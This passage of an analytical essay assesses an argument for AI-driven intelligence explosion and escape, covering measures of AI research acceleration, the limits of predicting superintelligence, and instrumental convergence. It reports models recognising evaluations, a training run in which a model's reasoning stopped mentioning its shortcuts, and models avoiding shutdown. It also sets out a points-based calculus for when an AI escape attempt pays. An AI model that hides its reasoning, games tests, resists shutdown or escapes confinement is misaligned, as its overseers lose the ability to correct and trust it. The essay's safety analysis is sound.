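The published estimates of r, which has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up, come from years when people did almost all AI research. AI now does a good deal of the work, so labs can begin to check whether its help makes AI improve faster.

Four common measures of this help are the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it completes unaided, the speed-up of a whole research program, and the rate at which new models become more capable. Step 2 is a claim about how fast AI improves, so only the last two test it directly. A lab where AI writes all the code could improve its models no faster than before if writing code had not been limiting its progress.

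### Code and computing bills

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference in 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) points out that the evidence on productivity is much more contested than this figure suggests. AI makes code easier to produce, so people ask for more of it. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an AI starts adding another 400 lines of scripts for drawing charts, AI writes 80% of the code, but the programmer's own work goes no faster.

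The share also depends on what counts as AI's work. A commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), reports that AI completed 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind by September 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI gave figures of 80–90%. But only 11.9% of DeepMind's pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous, and even these could include one or two rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote core parts.

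Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure the amount of work instead. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

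Labs can also track their spending on agents. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use at more than $600 a day in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found similarly fast growth. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. If an agent's day were worth a researcher's day, that would be like quadrupling the staff. OpenAI does not claim this, and it expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. They measure the effort that goes into research, and more expensive models raise spending even when nobody gets more done.

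### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

Task figures are more informative than code figures because a task has a result that somebody wanted. In September, OpenAI described how it produced its task figures. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

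The sample therefore covers work that researchers chose to hand over and whose result could be checked, not a random selection of AI research. It would tend to exclude deciding which of three projects to drop, for example, because that has no clear right answer. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

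OpenAI published new figures on November 18, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). These count only success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

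OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. That could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Or they may learn which tasks agents are good at and stop assigning the others, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

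The results also vary widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In September, agents were producing more in every category of research activity than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

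Doubling an agent's success rate from 23% to 46% can speed up a researcher by much less than a factor of two. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the average time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or about 2.8 hours, which saves almost nothing. At 46% it is about 2.1 hours, so the researcher gets through such tasks about 1.4 times as fast as without the agent.

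### From tasks to a whole research program

Even when AI greatly speeds up most tasks, the whole project can speed up much less. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still go only five times faster.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/s). The table shows how this speed-up grows as AI takes over more of the work.

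| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 |

The share of the work that AI does has to be measured by the time that work used to take. If AI does 80% of the tasks, but those tasks took only 30% of the time, doing them ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of about 1.4.

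The table also shows why a small speed-up today is only weak evidence against an explosion. If AI is 100 times faster than people, increasing its share of the work from 50% to 80% raises the overall speed-up from 2 times to about 5, while increasing its share from 95% to 99% raises the speed-up from 17 times to 50. Most of the acceleration would come when AI took over the last few tasks that people do, so people who accept step 2 and people who doubt it can both expect modest results in 2026.

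Some of the remaining time goes on waiting for training runs and for chips. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are scarce. After it restricted its Astra models to more secure computers, the computing power used for Astra's reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and error) fell by 59% in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they moved work on other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

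A survey in OpenAI's November post comes closer to measuring the whole program. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, these answers mean the agents are worth as much as 1.43 times as many chips (1/0.7) or 1.67 times as many people (1/0.6). If people and chips matter equally, and doubling both doubles progress, the speed-up is the square root of these numbers, or about 1.2 to 1.3, which is well below 3.6. The question was hypothetical, and people who are used to a tool may overrate it.

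### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" means the whole process, from ideas to a finished model. Google also found that AI was automating some parts of the research, with people still involved. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

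*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, that the *Financial Times* published on November 29. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. AI was helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug successors, but he didn't claim that this process ran without people.

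Both statements could be true. When ideas get harder to find, a lab has to put in more effort each year to keep up its pace, and in the past it did so largely by hiring. If AI now supplies the extra effort, it can be a major factor in improving every new model without speeding up progress, so AI would be helping to improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

The research may also have sped up after Google collected its data. The release of three of the four Gemini 4 models after Argon is poor evidence for this, because the four models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a lab can develop several such models side by side and release them within five weeks.

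The October finding deserves more weight because it concerns the whole program and rests partly on a measured trend. Google has some reason to understate acceleration in a safety report, though, just as an executive promoting new models has reason to overstate it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a stronger claim than Kavukcuoglu's. 凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in September that AI progress had clearly sped up since the summer, and that an important reason was that AI was doing more to build its successors. Critics suspected that large labs calling for a slowdown wanted rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Amodei knows about unreleased models, so his claim is some evidence, but it needs checking against measurements of capability.

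### The trend in capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

The line didn't bend when researchers began to rely on agents. The median OpenAI researcher used them only modestly at the start of 2026 but every day by August. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, when the line was at 162.0, and no model released between then and mid-August beat it in Epoch's data. This doesn't support Amodei's claim about the summer, although the labs may have had better models that they hadn't released.

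*The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, however, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, at the very top of the expected range. The straight line implies about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. The record had risen at about 28 points a year since Claude Fable 5 in June, twice the usual rate, and at about 21 points a year since Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166.

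Even a lasting bend wouldn't prove that AI caused it. The rate more than doubled in 2024, when AI agents did little research, because labs had found a better way to train models. The index also has no natural unit, so a straight line on it doesn't mean that software efficiency is growing by the same percentage each year. METR's measure, the length of the tasks AI can complete, has a clearer meaning. Its doubling time is 131 days, and a sustained fall below that would be a sign of acceleration.

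### When more chips look like self-improvement

Labs keep buying chips, and models improve when they train on more of them. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Suppose a lab's stock of chips and the efficiency of its software both grow 2.5-fold in a year, so it can do 6.25 times as much useful computation. If the lab quadruples its chips the next year and its software efficiency again grows 2.5-fold, the total grows tenfold. From outside, AI progress appears to have sped up just as AI was taking over more of the research, but the lab only bought more chips. Google explains Argon's score partly in this way.

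Chips also affect the research itself. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Codex use had increased too, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. If researchers run twice as many experiments because they have twice as many chips, they will probably find better software sooner, with or without help from AI.

A better test is to measure how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed score. Suppose this falls from 1,000 chips for a month to 400 over one year, and then to 100 over the next. Software efficiency has improved 2.5-fold and then fourfold, so software progress has sped up. If the lab's supply of chips for experiments and its number of researchers grew no faster in the second year, AI's help becomes the most likely explanation. Someone who looked only at the capability trend could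 also miss a real speed-up from AI, because a slowdown in chip purchases could cancel it out and leave the trend straight.

### What people conclude from the same evidence

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop on automating AI research at which experts disagreed about what the labs' growing use of AI means. Some take it as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps followed by a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand and control. Others think AI is one more of the software tools that researchers have always used.

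Tests of open-ended work support the second view. Epoch AI gave leading models realistic tasks from its own research, graded the results by hand, and published them in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, the models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. OpenAI likewise maintains that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. By Amdahl's law, the open-ended parts now limit the speed-up. But the same law implies that progress could jump if AI learned to do them, so these results are better evidence about when step 1 will happen than about what would follow.

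Ege Erdil's 20% forecast for an explosion before 2029 covers steps 1 and 2 together, so he may be less skeptical of step 2 than the figure suggests. The probability of step 2 alone is 20% divided by the chance that step 1 happens early enough. If Erdil puts that chance at 40%, the implied probability of step 2 is 0.2/0.4, or 50%, and if he puts it at 25%, the result is 80%.

### Results that would change the estimate

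The measurements so far should barely change an estimate of the probability that step 2 is true. For example, a reader might start at 40% and think that a roughly steady trend during partial automation was 90% likely if step 2 is true and 95% likely if it is false. The updated probability would be (0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.95), or about 39%. The high scores of November 2026 might raise it by a few percentage points, but more chips could explain those scores.

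The next year of the capability index will be more informative. The record in November 2027 should be about 182, near the old trend line, if Claude Fable 5.2 was a lucky outlier, about 188 if November's jump was real but happened only once, and about 195 if the faster pace of the past year continues. A score near 195 should raise the probability of step 2, provided that the growth in chips hasn't sped up as well. A faster fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score would be stronger evidence, because it would come from better software.

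A lab could also randomly assign some research teams to work without agents for three months, give every team the same number of chips, and compare how much each team improves a model. If agents made research two or three times as fast, and the speed-up grew with each generation of agents, that would be a good reason to raise the estimate. It would be a reason to lower the estimate if the speed-up stayed at a factor of 1.2 while agents took over most of the tasks.

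The estimate should fall most if the trend stays steady after AI has taken over nearly all the research, including the choice of what to work on. If a year of such a steady trend is 20% likely when step 2 is true and 80% likely when it is false, observing it should lower the same reader's estimate from 40% to about 14%. A capability trend that flattened whenever labs bought fewer chips would also count against step 2, since it would suggest that most of the gains had come from hardware.

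## Step 3: whether its makers could still predict it

If steps 1 and 2 have happened, an AI is now far more intelligent than its makers. Step 3 is that they can no longer predict its actions well enough to rule out an escape. A reasonable standard for ruling one out is that the makers have good grounds for putting its chance below, say, 1% a year. Requiring certainty would be too strict, since nobody is certain even that a bridge will stand until tomorrow.

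People often meet such a standard without predicting behavior in detail. A zookeeper doesn't know where a tiger will walk this afternoon, but knows it can't jump over a high enough wall. Step 3 depends on whether the makers of a superintelligence could know its limits in a similar way.

### The chess argument

The usual argument for step 3 goes back to a problem Vinge had as a novelist. He wanted to write about a person with greatly amplified intelligence, but he couldn't work out what such a character would think of without thinking of it himself. In 1993 he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future".

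Yudkowsky and others explain the point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well by making the same moves. A weaker player, such as any of its programmers, therefore couldn't know all its moves in advance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, limits the claim to activities too complicated for perfect play. Most adults know the best move in every position of tic-tac-toe, so no machine can surprise them by playing it better.

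Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win. As the program improved, they became less able to guess its next move but more confident that it would win.

A strong chess player's moves are unpredictable in a different way from dice rolls. Suppose a person playing Deep Blue thinks it has a 30% chance of making one move, a 20% chance of making another, and so on, and a second machine picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The person is equally unsure what either machine will do next, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random machine. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, the person has probably missed something, whereas a strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder.

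The confident part of this forecast is that the AI will achieve its goals. That is reassuring to someone guarding the AI only if they know what its goals are and that none of them requires it to leave confinement.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and so predict every move. That is right in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play.

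An AI's makers could run a copy of the AI and watch what it does. But to predict the original exactly, they would have to know in advance everything it will see and show the copy the same things. Otherwise they are testing the copy in situations they consider similar, which is useful only if the AI behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

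The proof rules out predicting all of the system's decisions, but not predicting some of them. A chess beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will capture an undefended queen, even though the beginner is a much weaker player. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, and he accepts that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance.

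He also concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because people can be sure a system won't do certain things even when they can't predict what it will do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. Knowing this doesn't require understanding how the program plays, because the program can only output chess moves.

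Some limits would apply to a superintelligence too. One example Yampolskiy collects is that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because people understand chemistry well enough to rule it out. Michael Nielsen argued that people could still use the laws of physics to make useful predictions about a world with a dominant AI.

Such limits are only as reliable as people's knowledge of the subject, and people know much less about psychology than about chemistry. Yampolskiy also cites the argument that people in the tenth century couldn't have contained people from the twentieth, even though both had the same kind of brain. For example, a tenth-century guard trying to stop messages from leaving a castle wouldn't have known about radio.

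This is a serious problem for a useful AI because people act on its answers. An AI that designs drugs or writes software affects the world through everyone who uses the results, while a chess program only makes moves in a game. Its makers could know the AI's limits much better by restricting it to much simpler outputs, but they would give up most of what they built it for.

### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it will behave in a particular way, such as producing a certain output. The only exceptions are trivial, such as behavior that every program shows.

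Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for whether a program ever connects to the internet. To find out whether some program P finishes, they could write a new program that runs P without internet access and connects once P is done. The new program connects only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. No method can do this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

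The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. For example, a short program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and connect to the internet if it found one. In 1990 nobody could be sure whether it would ever connect. Andrew Wiles has since proved that no counterexample exists, so we now know that it never will.

Proofs are much easier when programmers design the software to be checked. Engineers have proved, for instance, that the code of seL4, a small operating-system core, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem applies only to a checker that must give the right answer every time, so a checker can still work if it may leave some programs undecided. A company could reject every program it can't prove harmless. This would exclude many harmless programs but let no dangerous ones through, as long as the proofs' assumptions held.

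Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who go further than the theorem does and argue that there are theoretical limits to verifying "a particular piece of code" without running it. But people have verified particular pieces of code without running them. Running a program often wouldn't verify it either, because a program that behaves well for a year might misbehave the next day.

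Leading AI models are a harder case because nobody designed them to be checked. Nobody knows how to state "it will not try to escape" as a theorem about a model's weights. It is more realistic to prove things about the ordinary software around a model, such as a filter that passes only one of four permitted answers. AI may make this much cheaper. Even then, the proof would cover only the filter, and would depend on assumptions about the hardware and about what people do with the answers. (The same mathematics lies behind a theorem on containing a superintelligence, which bears on step 5.)

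Some systems that are unpredictable in detail are predictable on a larger scale. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple programs that update a grid of cells by fixed rules. They found that a simpler model can sometimes reproduce the overall behavior even when nobody can shortcut the detailed calculation. Similarly, engineers predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. But unlike gas molecules, an AI could look for a weak spot in its container, and it might find the one unlikely sequence of actions that the larger-scale model leaves out.

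### Kruel's dilemma

Before a self-improving AI changes itself, it needs to know what the changed version will do. If it can work this out, its makers can too, by using the AI's own methods, as Kruel points out. Without that knowledge, the AI has no good reason to go ahead with the change.

If Kruel is right, steps 2 and 3 can't both be true. Either the AI would never improve itself far beyond people, or its makers could still predict it when it did. The argument would then fail even if each step seemed likely on its own.

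However, an AI can have good reason to build a successor whose actions it can't predict. Deep Blue's programmers were justified in expecting it to play well, although they didn't know its moves. As Arbital points out, anyone who designs an agent more intelligent than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. The AI could also try out changes and test the results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, although an AI that cared about preserving its goals would want more evidence than a test score.

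The other half of the dilemma assumes that the makers could use whatever methods the AI uses. By step 3 the AI knows more than they do, and its methods may rest on ideas that would take people years to learn. The makers could ask the AI to explain its methods, but they would then depend on it for evidence about itself.

Kruel also assumed that the makers could inspect the AI's algorithms, which would prevent it from lying to them. This assumption doesn't hold for a trained network, because nobody can read a model's plans from its weights.

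These replies do not refute all of Kruel's point. If the AI can learn about its successors by testing them, so can its makers. The makers would probably be about as good at testing as the AI when an explosion began, and they could insist on testing every generation before it ran freely.

The AI can find out whether a successor is better at research from its average score on a few hundred tasks, but the makers need to rule out even rare escape attempts, which is much harder. If a model goes through 1,000 tests without trying to escape, the chance that it tries in any one situation could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. Over a million real situations, that rate would mean about 3,000 attempts. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the makers would need about three million clean tests. These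 figures assume that the tests resemble real situations and that the model can't tell the difference.

### Tests that a model can recognize

That last assumption is already doubtful. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a document on the safety of its new models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card's main findings, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had.

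In one test of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave it difficult hacking problems and planted an extra answer in the software that ran the test, where the model wasn't supposed to look. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get that answer. But in about half of the runs, it discussed in its written reasoning how OpenAI would grade it, so it may have recognized a trap. OpenAI later added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

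A test is much less informative when a model can recognize it. Suppose the makers think there is a 20% chance that a model would try to escape given a real opportunity. Suppose also that such a dangerous model fails the test 90% of the time if it can't recognize it, while a harmless model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognizes the test 80% of the time and then behaves well. It passes 82% of the time, and a pass lowers the makers' estimate only from 20% to 17%.

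Evaluation awareness doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra would behave worse outside tests, since someone who knows they are being watched may be honest anyway. The new model also scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its makers intend. But OpenAI has less reason than before to trust those scores, and Mowshowitz takes similar scores on less trustworthy tests as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. Labs can partly make up for this by studying how models behave in real work, where fewer cues suggest a test.

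### Reading a model's reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is probably the best way for their makers to predict them. This works only if a model includes what it is about to do in that reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

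Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112 to about 460.

It was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. A comparable run without this kind of pressure on the reasoning showed no such change, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it. Training rewarded the model for leaving certain things out, so the model didn't need to be very intelligent or to have any plan to mislead people. The makers of an AI could therefore lose a source of predictions by mistake, long before step 2.

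The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, and Google found the rest because its researchers could also examine the solutions. Finding them would be much harder if no person understood the AI's work. Mowshowitz, who is generally pessimistic about OpenAI's monitoring, thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular escape attempts by current models.

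### An outside review of a developer's forecast

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic tried to combine evidence of this kind into an overall judgment about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The report argues that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in Anthropic's models, based partly on the company's experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

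METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

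The conclusion that the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is like the zookeeper's knowledge that the tiger can't jump the wall. It can be a good reason to accept the risk from a model in 2026, but it would no longer hold if step 2 happened. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations of its argument, that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognize tests more often than it believes.

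Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. In an intelligence explosion, the AI might change more in those few months than models now change in several years.

### How likely step 3 is

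None of this evidence comes from a superintelligence, and today's makers know roughly how their models will respond to most requests. But step 3 is about ruling out an escape, and METR's reviewers didn't think Anthropic could confidently rule out misalignment even in models whose abilities are still limited. It would be surprising if ruling it out became easier with an AI far more intelligent than its makers.

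The makers might still be able to predict the AI's behavior. They might restrict it to outputs so simple that they could prove what it can affect. Or earlier generations of AI might help people learn to read a network's goals from its weights, using methods people could check themselves. Both are more likely if the explosion takes years rather than months, and both require the makers to accept delays while competitors go ahead. A probability of about 85% for step 3, given steps 1 and 2, seems reasonable, and anything from 70% to 95% is defensible. Someone who expects a slow explosion and a cautious developer would have reason to choose a figure near the bottom of that range.

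## Steps 4 and 5: whether it would try to get out, and whether it could

An AI might stay confined even if its makers can't predict what it will do. Step 4 is that it tries to escape, and step 5 is that it succeeds and its makers can't reverse the escape. Whether it tries depends mostly on its goals, and its success depends mostly on its abilities and the confinement.

### Why almost any goal might lead to an attempt

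The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers deliberately prevented it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody designed it to value its own survival.

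Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general idea "instrumental convergence". A few things will probably help an AI whatever its final goal is, so AIs with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same things. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

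A confined AI runs on computers that its makers can switch off, and it has only the chips they give it. Suppose its goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If it got out, it might use far more computers, and nobody could stop the calculation. Bostrom adds that software can make exact copies of itself, so an AI might care little about any one copy as long as something with its goals carries on. Such an AI might accept shutdown but have a strong reason to resist retraining, which could change its goals.

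This argument applies only to an AI that makes plans about the world. A chess program doesn't resist shutdown, because it considers only chess moves. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, denies that the kinds of goal-seeking algorithms that existed then could be dangerous in the way Omohundro described. That was a fair point about chess programs, but an AI that has been through step 2 must know a great deal about computers, AI research and itself.

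Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to test whether the argument holds for an agent with randomly chosen desires. Even this agent leaned toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving its desires. It's unclear whether the first tendency would lead a confined AI to stay or try to escape. Staying leaves a lot to chance because its makers might retrain it at any time, but so does an escape that might fail.

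A superintelligence might also see that escaping was wrong. Chalmers considers a view he takes from Kant, that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". He leans toward Hume's view that a perfectly rational being can have any goals. Bostrom similarly argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Even if Kant was right, step 4 could still be true, because a perfectly moral AI might decide that it ought to leave, for example if its owners were using it to start a war.

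### When an attempt is worth the risk

An AI can often get resources without escaping. If its makers keep buying chips for it and have no plans to change its goals, it may do better by staying. Shulman (2010) argues that Omohundro's reasoning is less threatening when an AI can't be confident of winning a conflict with people. The AI has to weigh what it would get by cooperating against what it would get from an escape attempt that might fail.

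Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100 points, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60. It should try to escape only if it has more than a 60% chance of success. If its makers treat it so well that cooperation is worth 90 points, it needs more than a 90% chance. But if they are about to replace its goals, cooperation may be worth only 10 points, and any chance above 10% is enough.

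Steps 4 and 5 are connected because an AI that judges its chances well will mostly try to escape when it is likely to succeed. The success rate of a superintelligence's attempts should therefore be higher than its general ability to escape would suggest. For the same reason, an AI that never tries while it is weak may try later. Bostrom warns that an AI that cooperates because doing so serves its goals could change its behavior as soon as its situation changes.

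Shulman suggests that people might reduce the danger by building AIs whose demands they could easily satisfy. Hanson proposes handling conflicts between people and machines through contracts and law, much as older generations pay younger ones to respect certain obligations. Chalmers doubts that people could offer enough to AIs much more powerful than themselves, or that such AIs would have much reason to respect human law. People would need to offer less to an AI with modest wants, so Hanson's proposal depends on something like Shulman's.

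### Goals with limits

Kruel thinks most AIs would have modest goals. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he argues that people capable of building an AI that could take over the universe would be very unlikely to forget to limit the time, space and energy it uses. A goal such as making paperclips doesn't specify how fast to make them, and Kruel writes that an AI could even wait for paperclips to form by chance without being irrational. Its goal could also be to make paperclips only for as long as it runs, which would leave it indifferent to being turned off.

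Kruel imagines Apple building an AI that answers questions. If a customer asks it what 1 + 1 is, it shouldn't search all of mathematics for a hidden contradiction before replying. Customers want a good answer in a reasonable time, so Apple would build an AI that stops when its answer is good enough.

Bostrom's reply to this kind of objection was that an AI told to make just 32 paperclips might still want unlimited resources, because it could always check again that it had really made 32 good ones. Suppose it values success at 1,000 points and is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. Another check that raises this to 99.95% is worth half a point. If the AI loses no points by checking, it should check and then look for a way to check again, but if each check deducts one point, it should stop.

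A small goal therefore isn't enough to keep an AI's behavior small. The AI also has to try to limit its own effort and its effects on everything else. Kruel is right that designers could want this, but he imagines them writing the limits into the AI's goal. Developers of current models can't do that. They train a model and hope it learns to respect limits, but it may learn something slightly different.

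Kruel also claimed that an AI won't care about being turned off unless somebody explicitly programs it to. In a newsletter, Jack Clark describes tests by Palisade Research in which some OpenAI models avoided shutdown, sometimes even when asked to allow it. These models were far from superintelligent, but nobody is known to have programmed them to protect themselves.

Commercial pressure can also work against limits on an AI's effort. Apple's customers don't want an AI to spend a week on 1 + 1, but a lab that gives an AI a difficult research problem wants it to keep trying when its first ten ideas fail. As developers reward persistence more, they can rely less on an AI to do very little.

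### One exception among many

The person who posted the four claims in 2011 answered that even if one self-modifying AI does no harm, somebody will build another. On this view, the danger remains even if most such AIs are harmless, because it takes only one that isn't.

This argument is persuasive if people build many different superintelligent AIs, because even if Kruel is right that most designs would do very little, that would not necessarily make step 4 unlikely. It is much weaker if they run a million copies of one well-behaved model.

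The reply also fails if an early, well-behaved superintelligence prevents people from building dangerous ones. Goertzel proposed a similar system, an "AI Nanny" that would watch for attempts to build more advanced AI and stop them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers objects that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably build a more intelligent ordinary AI first. This is a serious problem if several labs have made similar progress, but less serious if the leader is a year ahead.

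The exception must also have gone through steps 2 and 3, so a weak AI that escapes from a careless company isn't enough. A lab deciding whether to run a particular AI also gets little help from a forecast that some AI will try to escape this century.

### Leakproof confinement

If the AI does try, step 5 depends on what its makers have put in its way. The most ambitious proposal is what Chalmers calls a "leakproof singularity". People would create the AI inside a simulated world, with laws that leave no way out, and study it there before deciding whether to give it access to ours. According to Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, a blog post about a talk Chalmers gave that year, the rules included going slowly, giving the AI no outside input and allowing "no red pills". (In the film *The Matrix*, a red pill lets people leave a simulated world.)

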